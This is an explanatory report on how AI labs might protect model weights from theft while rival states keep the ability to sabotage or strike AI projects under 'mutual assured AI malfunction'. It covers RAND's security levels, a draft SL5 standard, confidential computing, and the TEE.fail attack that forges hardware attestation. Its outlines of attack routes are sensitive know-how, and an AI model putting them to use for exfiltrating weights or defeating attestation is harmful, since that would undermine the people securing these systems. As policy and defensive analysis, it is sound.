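# Which AI lab security measures stop weight theft without blocking rival strikes

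## Weight theft, disabling attacks and how to sort protections

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs enormous quantities of text through a program, which adjusts billions of these numbers to improve its predictions. The finished weights contain nearly all of the model's abilities and are stored as a very large file. Anyone who copies that file and has suitable computers can run the model.

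A hostile state could steal a rival's model weights, or it could try to stop the project altogether through sabotage, hacking or bombs. Some strategists want companies to protect the weights from theft while rival powers keep the ability to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects, a form of deterrence known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Whether both are possible depends on what each protection does in practice, which can be easy to overlook because the word "security" covers everything from passwords to bunkers.

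### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a model costs far more than copying it. In its report on securing model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Besides money, a developer needs good training data and a stock of engineering tricks.

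Someone who steals a model's weights skips the work of making the model. RAND listed only two things the thief would still need: the architecture (the network's design), which the thief might work out from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND priced that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Prices have changed since 2024, but making a model is so much more expensive than running one that the argument would hold at almost any updated price.

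The thief also escapes supervision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban accounts, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy on someone else's computers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says users can strip the safeguards out of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A thief can do the same to a stolen model and, as Bengio and colleagues note, faces none of the legal or commercial pressure that restrains a legitimate developer. No one can recall a copy once it has spread.

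The value of stolen weights depends on what people can already download for free. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so stolen weights lose value quickly. But a state that believes it is in a race may still highly value a lead of a few months.

### Taking and breaking

A thief has to get the weights out of the building. RAND noted that the weights of frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot and prevent. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not its weights. Much of the defence can therefore consist of limiting how fast data leaves or cutting the connection entirely.

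An attacker who only wants to stop the project can cut the power, wreck the chips or corrupt the training software, without taking any data out or even finding the weights. A thief needs the machines to keep working until the weights are copied, and would prefer that nobody ever notice the theft.

Theft and disabling attacks also differ in their aftermath. A thief keeps the model permanently, though the owner still has it too. After a successful disabling attack, nobody has gained a model, and the owner can start repairing the damage. How long repairs take depends a lot on back-ups. A spare copy of the weights in another city protects very well against a fire or a missile, but it also increases the risk of theft. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the routes a thief could use.

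Security engineers have a standard vocabulary for this. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read the data. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the data or the system without permission. *Availability* means that the system works when its owners need it. Weight theft breaches confidentiality and can leave the other two untouched, whereas disabling attacks go after integrity and availability and come in three kinds:

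- **Covert sabotage** is hidden interference, by insiders or through computers, that spoils a project's work. A training run might produce a worse model than it should, with nobody sure why. This is mainly an attack on integrity, and it works best while the victim suspects an ordinary fault.
- **An overt cyberattack** wipes or locks computers openly. The victim knows at once that something has happened, though perhaps not who did it. The main target is availability.
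- **A kinetic strike** is a physical attack on a site or its power supply with missiles, bombs or drones. It also takes away availability, and computer security has almost nothing to say about it.

Theft and the two computer-based kinds of attack often begin the same way. To show that thieves could reach weights through software flaws, RAND cited two attacks that were not thefts. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and locked their files for ransom, and NotPetya destroyed files and cost its victims more than $10 billion by some estimates. An intruder who gets deep enough into a network can often either copy data or do damage, so keeping intruders out tends to hinder both theft and attack, while stopping data from leaving mostly hinders theft.

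### RAND's scale

Most discussion of weight security now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on published material about past attacks and interviews with 32 people. The interviewees were six national security officials, six information security specialists from industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

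RAND used this to draw up a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribery, tampering with equipment and military takeover. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

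The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. The score is the rough likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic protections. An attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if it was only one step in a longer operation. The experts rated eight of the vectors as probably infeasible for all but the two strongest classes, which consist largely of states.

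Finally, RAND defined five security levels, each named for the attacker it should stop. It placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack that the measure guards against.

| Level | What the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers, capable groups with other priorities |
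| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It thought that getting there would probably take help from the national security community.

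The scale is built on interviews, which may be the best source available on this subject. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the great majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of published cases would miss the attacks that matter most. People with inside experience can at least say that an attack is possible and roughly who could mount it.

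RAND's scores are experts' estimates, not measured success rates. They are not true averages either, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. RAND did not build a system to each level and test it against attackers, so the claim that a given set of measures achieves SL4 is an informed guess. More than half of the interviewees worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, which have an obvious interest in how demanding the levels are.

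Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale is therefore least reliable for rival states, the attackers that matter most for MAIM.

A more basic limit is that RAND looked only at theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It called integrity and availability important but didn't cover them, and it left out attacks such as training data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) because they would rarely help a thief. Its list includes armed break-in and military takeover as ways of reaching the weights, but it doesn't include missile strikes. A site could therefore meet every SL5 requirement and still be disabled by one bomb, and RAND's scores would not reflect that weakness.

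### The record of weight thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two accounts probably differ because Bengio and colleagues treat leaks and theft separately.

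The break-ins and leaks that came to light in 2026 do not seem to have changed this. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that in March a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model. The exposed files did not include weights. In July three researchers from the firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI tools. In October a start-up named Cathedral entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours through its sales and personnel software. It reached salaries, meeting transcripts and staff messages, but Anthropic said nobody had reached the weights. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports both break-ins, relaying the Cathedral story from the Washington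 Post.

Both sides in that dispute have a stake in it, since Cathedral sells AI security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Infobae takes the incidents as a sign that the labs guard their models closely but protect their office software only as well as any other business does. That may be so, but the same article says that nobody tried to reach a model, so the incidents didn't test how well the models are protected.

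Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, however, relays a Financial Times story, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the story. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, who said that neither fully meets SL3. If she is right, both companies can probably keep out criminals, but a determined state would have a fair chance of stealing their weights.

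Stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND observed that most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The lack of a confirmed theft is decent evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model and published it, but weak evidence that no intelligence service has a copy.

Two other practices appear in the same headlines as weight theft but should be distinguished from it. One is theft of access. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes attackers who find models left open on the internet and run their own jobs on them while the owner pays. The weights stay on the owner's systems, and the owner can end the abuse by shutting off outside access.

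The other is distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses at least seven Chinese laboratories of secretly doing this to Claude. *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that, in the largest campaign, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. These are one company's claims about its competitors. Even if they are accurate, the result is an imitation of Claude and not a copy, made through ordinary access to the service. RAND did include distillation among its 38 vectors, so its definition of the threat is somewhat wider than unauthorised copying of the weights file. However well a laboratory protects its weights, that protection does not stop a paying customer from collecting the model's answers.

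### A sorting test

RAND's levels measure only resistance to theft, so sorting protections by their effect on both theft and disabling attacks requires a different test. The first part of the test is how much a measure reduces the chance that a thief gets a usable copy of the weights. The second is how much it reduces the chance that each kind of disabling attack succeeds, whether covert sabotage, overt cyberattack or kinetic strike. An attack succeeds if the project stops or loses enough work to matter.

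Each grade compares a site that has the measure with the same site without it, against a stated attacker, because a measure that defeats a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence agency. The grades are rough levels, not percentages, and they can be negative. A spare copy of the weights, for example, helps against a missile but makes theft easier. The measures of most interest to anyone who wants the MAIM combination are those that hinder theft much more than they hinder disabling attacks.

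Disk encryption is a simple example of a measure that protects against some kinds of weight theft but does almost nothing against disabling attacks. It scrambles the stored weights so that only someone with the key can read them, which works very well against a thief who steals the disk. It works much less well against a thief who reaches the weights while the model is running, when ordinary encryption has to be undone. An attacker who wants to disable the model can erase encrypted data as easily as plain data, or bomb the hardware that holds it. Encryption may make it harder for a saboteur to make a subtle, well-aimed change to the weights, but ruining the file outright takes no key. It may even create a new weak point, since an owner who loses every copy of the key also loses the weights.

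A thick concrete roof, by contrast, does nothing to stop theft over the network, hidden sabotage or open cyberattacks, and little to stop theft by an employee who uses the door. It does help against a kinetic strike, but how much depends on the weapon and on what else the site needs to run. A roof over the server hall does not protect the substation outside the fence, and the machines cannot run without power.

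## The case for guarding weights while leaving AI sites open to attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for leaving AI sites open to attack and introduced the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without bringing one on itself.

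MAIM is only partly like MAD. A state under MAD threatens to retaliate against cities after an attack, whereas a state under MAIM threatens to strike first, against a rival's AI project, before the AI is ready. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat works even if the victim never learns who attacked. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever makes it fail.

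### Why rivals would attack

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task. It runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals. Superhuman AI scientists might design new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence.
2. The rivals couldn't rely on that state's promises. If it lost control of its AI, they would be in danger anyway.
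3. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see how it turned out.
4. They have the means to do so.
5. A state that knows all this will hesitate to make a bid for dominance.

Security measures bear mainly on step 4, for which Hendrycks and Khoja give three reasons. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in sites too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is "remarkably lax". The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. An owner could try to fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money away from building better AI.

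Anyone worried about weight theft wants labs to fix their lax security. If the labs did, step 4 would depend much more on missiles and chip supplies.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks from mildest to most dangerous. First, intelligence services spy on a rival to learn what it is building and what they would have to hit. The next step is covert sabotage of the data, the model or the training run. If that fails, a state can turn to overt cyberattacks on the data centre or the systems that cool and power it.

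Kinetic strikes on the site come above that, though the authors think they will probably be unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, the conflict spreads beyond AI, and states threaten other things their rivals value or resort to wider hostilities.

The ladder gives governments options between protesting and bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja also see it as a way to communicate, since each step shows the rival how alarmed the attacker is and how much further it might go.

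Surprisingly, the paper's diagram of the ladder lists "Model weights stolen" on the covert-sabotage rung. Theft doesn't sabotage anything, but it can end the monopoly that rivals fear. The paper therefore counts weight theft among the ways states may restore the balance, but elsewhere it recommends that companies protect their weights from theft.

Hendrycks and colleagues think some version of this standoff will arise on its own, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They want rivals to understand the escalation ladder in advance, and they want data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They also want ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers.

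Finally, they recommend "Formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications". These fortifications include burying data centres, which they consider slow and enormously expensive anyway. The closest precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles.

### How secure the weights should be

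The paper's advice on information security addresses a different danger, which is that widely available AI could give terrorists the abilities of expert hackers and virologists. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to keep weights from terrorists and from insiders who might leak them for ideological reasons. This aim corresponds to roughly SL3 on RAND's scale.

They don't ask companies to keep out the strongest states. One of their headings reads "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible", and they argue that the measures needed for such security would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". These two objections are in some tension. If nobody can keep a superpower out, then trying to do so wastes money but doesn't stop the superpower from seeing what the company is doing, so the attempt is dangerous only if it works or the rival thinks it will.

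The claim that such security is implausible is also less convincing than it was. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design meant to protect AI models from advanced nation-state attackers, and RAND believes it can be built today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts. It uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified.

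These centres are for inference, or running a finished model. Training a new one is probably harder to seal off, since researchers keep changing the code and need to study the results. A design is also weaker evidence than a building that has withstood attacks by an intelligence service. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that important defences against advanced states still lack funding, including protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a chip's power use. "Implausible" now looks too strong for a small centre that runs finished models, though it may still be right for a whole company that trains them.

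RAND's design is meant to protect confidentiality and integrity, but not availability. It should therefore hinder both theft and hidden tampering, while a missile strike would presumably still work. This is close to what supporters of MAIM want, except that it also removes some of the covert options on MAIM's escalation ladder.

Such protection might alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency gives others "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. They use "harden" for protection against sabotage in general, so the warning covers computer security as well as physical defenses. A government that suddenly sealed off its largest AI project would certainly attract attention. But the same security keeps out criminals, so a rival can't infer a bid for dominance from it alone. Refusing to be transparent may reveal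 much more. Hendrycks and Khoja reason from incentives and offer no case in which an AI company's security frightened a foreign government.

The original paper also recommends at least one strong protection, listing air gaps among its measures for making AI safer. An air gap installed to help contain a dangerous AI also keeps out foreign hackers.

### Letting states in while keeping terrorists out

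Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, state the problem more directly than the MAIM paper. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the means for an international halt to frontier AI. They write that a standoff based on sabotage requires security that keeps models from spreading to non-state actors but is "weak enough to enable countries to see each other's progress and sabotage each other". They treat it as an open question whether security will meet both requirements.

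Lab security may be at this level now, if the reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 are accurate, and nobody had to negotiate a treaty to get there.

There are two reasons to doubt that the gap between security that stops terrorists and security that stops states will last. The first is the MAIM paper's own prediction that AI will put capable hacking within reach of rogue actors. If terrorists can hire, steal or download the skills of a good intelligence service, the defences that stop them will have to be nearly as good as those that stop states. The gap would then shrink, and it could close.

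Second, a state that steals weights becomes responsible for guarding them. The original owner has no say in how well a foreign ministry protects its copy from terrorists. Anyone who tolerates theft by superpowers is therefore relying on the thieves' security, which is strange if the purpose is to stop the weights from spreading.

### Whether rivals need to be able to steal

Theft could still have a stabilising effect. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived. A state that can copy whatever its rival builds has less reason to bomb the rival's AI sites.

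On this reasoning, protecting the weights from a rival state takes away its least violent way of catching up and leaves it with sabotage and missile strikes. A company that reached SL5 would prevent theft but might make an attack more attractive.

How much weight theft matters depends on how useful the stolen copy is to the thief. A state with few advanced chips can run only a few copies of a model, so Russia might gain much less from a theft than China would. A stolen model can also become outdated. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out research on their own and design their successors. An owner in the middle of a recursion could have models far better than one stolen a month earlier. And if the danger is that the owner will lose control of its AI, a thief's having a copy does nothing to prevent that.

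So theft works best as a substitute for attack when progress is slow and the thief has plenty of computing power, and works badly in the sudden race that MAIM is meant for. The deterrent doesn't depend on theft, since a state can threaten to wreck a project whose result it can't copy. Even Hendrycks and Khoja's sentence about Russia mentions disrupting *or* stealing, which suggests that either would give such a state some hope.

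### Whether rivals need to be able to spy

Spying is much harder to do without. A government that can't tell what its rival is doing doesn't know when to attack, and the rival doesn't know what it could do safely. Jason Ross Arnold makes this the centre of his criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, so his own magazine published the attack on his theory.)

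Arnold raises four problems with tracking a rival's AI progress. First, the usual indicators, which are computing power, chips and data centres, can miss advances in algorithms, network architecture or the efficient use of data. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 because it had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American counterparts. Second, progress may come too quickly for spies to report it. Third, development is spread across many laboratories at many sites, which stretches any intelligence service. Fourth, spying can provoke the rival, who has every reason to respond with extreme secrecy.

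Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress is dangerous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. American sabotage then starts a needless conflict. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing until it is too late.

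Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM, unlike a plain race, depends on visibility because it asks governments to attack some projects and leave others alone. Their proposal to treat an intelligence recursion as grounds for disruption makes this harder. From the outside, a data center where AI is designing the next AI may look much like one where AI is answering customers, so telling them apart requires knowing what is happening inside.

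Rivals need this inside knowledge, and some theft protections are more likely than others to block it. A spy's report on what the model is doing may fill a page, far less data than the weights. A limit on how much data can leave the building could therefore stop the theft and let the report through. Strict vetting or complete isolation might stop both.

Arnold notes that there is "a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress" and stealing secrets to overtake it. A company that discovers an intruder can't know which one the intruder intended, so it will try to prevent both.

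Reliable inspections might solve this, because a state could guard its weights as tightly as it liked and still let its rivals verify that no recursion was under way. Hendrycks and Khoja list checks on the location of chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and say that such methods could eventually supplement espionage. They call the work on these methods early but promising. Arnold objects that AI-assisted verification doesn't exist yet and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

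Arnold judges Chinese laboratories much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the firms have close ties to the state and Chinese counterintelligence can operate freely at home, although many Chinese firms do publish their models. If he is right, the United States would give China more by tolerating foreign spies than it would get in return.

### Whether destruction alone would be enough

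If labs protected their weights and secrets perfectly but left their buildings exposed, a rival could still threaten to bomb the buildings. Security measures would then be simple to sort, with every protection against theft allowed and every bunker forbidden.

But the threat might not be believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates objections he raised earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, especially with no obvious threshold at which to attack. They feared that if both sides adopted the doctrine anyway, the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

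The number of targets is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI needs a few enormous sites, which would leave an attacker with few targets. Mazarr expects computing power to come from large linked systems, and Arnold expects development to be spread across many laboratories. On their view there are already many targets, and a ban on bunkers wouldn't reduce that number or stop it growing as companies build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons.

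Hendrycks and Khoja argue, as a fallback, that even a state that ignores the threat must spend heavily to protect itself, which slows its AI research. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to fault, because any rival can then be counted as either deterred, if it stays exposed, or delayed, if it protects itself. It also means that MAIM could still work against a state that builds a bunker, provided its rivals can act during the delay.

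Without the lower rungs of its escalation ladder, MAIM would come down to threatening a nuclear power with missile strikes. The proposal was plainly meant to work by milder means. Arnold quotes its reference to the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage" of a rival's project, and weight security is likely to make both harder.

The protections that the argument can accept depend on which abilities it needs rivals to keep:

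| What rivals must be able to do | Protections the argument can accept | Protections it must limit |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the site | Every protection against theft, up to SL5 | Burial, air defence, wide dispersal |
| Destroy the site and know what goes on there | Strong protection of the weights, if spies or inspectors can still learn what the project is doing | The same, plus strict secrecy about the project's work |
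| Also disable the project quietly, without missiles | Encryption of stored weights, limits on how much data can leave | The same, plus the strictest vetting and network isolation |
| Also steal the weights | Protection against criminals and ordinary insiders, about SL3 | The same, plus most of what SL4 and SL5 add |

Deterrence requires at least the abilities in the second row. The escalation ladder, which is meant to offer small steps before large ones, requires those in the third. Those in the fourth are needed only to address the worry about weak states losing hope, which is a fairly poor reason to leave weights within a superpower's reach. A supporter of MAIM could remove "Model weights stolen" from the ladder without losing much.

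### Proposals to protect against both

Several newer proposals reject the premise that AI sites should stay vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure in case the promises fail. He thinks MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, which in his view stayed peaceful because neither side could get away with a first strike. He also thinks that sites that are easy to destroy tempt an enemy to attack them.

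Karl Mueller, who wrote the earlier critique with Mazarr, has moved in a similar direction. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) call for a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI may give an adversary. They state explicitly that the strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it down.

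Neither proposal needs to separate theft protections from hardening, because both count as improvements. Mazarr, however, wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programmes while concealing parts of its own. If China follows the same advice, each side will find the other harder to observe, and a strategy meant to replace MAIM will have the same observability problem.

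*AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead proposes that the United States deter both theft and sabotage by committing to specific penalties, such as economic sanctions. Most of the detailed policy would stay classified, but a short public statement would warn adversaries. The plan conflicts with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to become more tolerant of efforts to disrupt a dangerous AI project, while the sanctions plan would treat those efforts as hostile acts. It also depends on knowing whom to punish, which may be feasible after a missile strike but not after a theft that nobody has noticed.

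Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, with no single moment at which anyone could gain total dominance. A government that shares this view loses little when its rival fortifies a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI improving AI could put one state far ahead within months or years. A government that believes them will see the fortified data centre as protecting a project it may be unable to stop.

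## Encryption, confidential computing and network isolation

Anyone who wants to stop thieves without fortifying buildings has to rely mainly on computer security. A laboratory can encrypt the weights, run them only on chips that hide data from the rest of the machine, cut its network off from the internet, restrict which programs can access the weights and limit how much data can leave. It needs several of these measures together, because each blocks only some routes to the weights. RAND warned that money spent on keeping out malicious code doesn't make up for weak physical security or for an employee who takes bribes.

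### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force has published a detailed plan for combining these measures. The non-profit group started in March 2025 to work out how AI companies could reach the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in March 2026, sets out version 0.1 of its requirements. About 100 people worked on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and staff from data-centre companies. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, but being listed does not imply endorsement.

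Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts, with knowledge years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A state backs them with infrastructure and secret access that it has built up over decades.

The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They wouldn't have to run at that level all the time, but they should be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip designs.

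Even this schedule may be too slow. The draft is meant mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the task force's host, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the current path companies probably won't reach SL5 before such automation arrives. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She called this her own estimate, since the companies don't publish their levels, but it roughly matches later press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic.

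The draft lists requirements, but nobody has yet built a laboratory that meets them and let an intelligence service try to break in. Some of the requirements depend on hardware that isn't on the market. Its contributors include chip providers and data-centre operators, who might sell the equipment and space it calls for. The draft acknowledges what isn't known, and its open questions are some of its most useful parts.

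### Encryption in storage and in transit

Encryption is the oldest and cheapest of these measures. RAND asks for it even at SL1, with keys of at least 128 bits, and raises the minimum to 256 bits at SL2. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so nobody can try them all at these lengths. A thief is better off stealing the key or a copy of the weights that was left unencrypted.

RAND's rules therefore deal largely with where keys and copies of the weights are kept. From SL2, the company must store keys in a dedicated management system and weights only on servers. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own laptops. From SL3, staff may no longer copy the weights freely, and the company must keep them in a few centrally managed places.

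Weights also need protection in transit. A large model runs across many chips that constantly exchange data, and someone who tapped the cables between them could collect parts of the model. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculations in AI, to encrypt everything they send one another. For connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If a spy finds a flaw in one device, the other should still protect the data.

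They aren't sure this is enough. One of their open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series.

Encryption of this kind still leaves the weights readable while the model is running.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights during use. In an ordinary AI server, a general-purpose processor called the host runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. Whoever controls the host can usually read the accelerators' memory. With confidential computing, the weights are readable only inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that neither the host nor its operators can access.

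In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each accelerator. Nobody can change the key or read it out. It gives the chip an identity that other chips can't copy, and it is the *root of trust* on which everything else depends.
2. When the accelerator starts up, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. It also records exactly what it has loaded.
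3. The accelerator signs this record with a protected key and sends it to the owner of the weights. This is called *attestation*. The owner can now check that a genuine chip is running approved software, without trusting the host's word for it.
4. The owner sends the weights in encrypted form. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory and only then decrypts them.
5. After the calculation, the accelerator encrypts anything sensitive before it lets the host back into that memory.

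A hacker who has taken over the host will then find only encrypted data. The accelerator must shut the host out before decrypting the weights, because the hacker could copy them if they were exposed even for an instant.

Enclaves can protect a bad program as well as a good one, so RAND sets conditions for using them with model weights. The enclave should generate the decryption key itself and never release it. It should run only code specified and audited in advance, and that code should output only the model's answers. The enclave should also withstand physical attacks, a condition that the accelerators of 2024 didn't meet.

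RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was important but thought it immature. It came fourth for importance when more than 20 leaders and experts ranked priorities for *AI Security Priorities*. Some of that paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring the company business. Confidential computing isn't among the recommendations they name.

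The same experts ranked a more ambitious idea eighth, a tamper-proof module that would hold the weights permanently. RAND had proposed something similar, modelled on the hardware security modules that protect the internet's most sensitive keys. Such a device would let people run a model or fine-tune it (adjust it with extra training), but would have no command for releasing the weights to anyone.

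This kind of device might be the best protection against theft, if it can be built. In 2024 RAND knew of no working example. It also didn't know how a large number of these devices could keep their weights synchronised during training, or how to stop a patient attacker from reconstructing the weights from the devices' outputs.

### What current accelerators lack

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators in early 2026 still fell short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on an enclave in the host's processor to protect memory and check code, rather than controlling these functions themselves. A weakness in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore expose data on an Nvidia chip.

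Commercial threat models, which list the attacks manufacturers promise to resist, also leave out physical attacks. The draft calls for tamper protection on every part of an accelerator that holds readable data, including the cores that do the calculating. For example, a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the owner's need to trust the host's processor. But turning a research design into a product takes years, and AI companies have to submit their requirements before the chip goes to manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. That depends largely on a few chip companies, whose other customers may not be concerned about theft by intelligence services.

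### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a firm called Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that exploits the lack of physical protection for enclaves in Intel and AMD server processors. The team used cheap off-the-shelf electronics, according to SC Media.

These processors encrypt whatever they write to the server's memory chips. The researchers attached a device that recorded the traffic between the processor and the memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same scrambled result every time (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone who records enough traffic can start to match those results to the original data. The team used this to extract attestation keys, which a server needs to prove it is genuine and protected.

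A server with stolen attestation keys can appear protected when it isn't. The researchers used the keys to run AI work on Nvidia accelerators with no enclave at all, and the checks still passed. This worked because, they told SecurityWeek, Nvidia's system relies on the processor's enclaves as its "trust anchor". Thiergart and colleagues criticize the same dependence in Blackwell. In principle, an owner who trusted a forged attestation could send the weights straight to a thief.

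Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had come out a few weeks earlier, but they worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* was the first to work on the newer DDR5, so companies can't solve the problem by buying the latest servers.

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms the research and repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to release a fix. This position is reasonable for a company whose customers mostly worry about remote hackers, but it is much less reassuring to an AI company that assumes its attacker has $1 billion and might bribe a technician.

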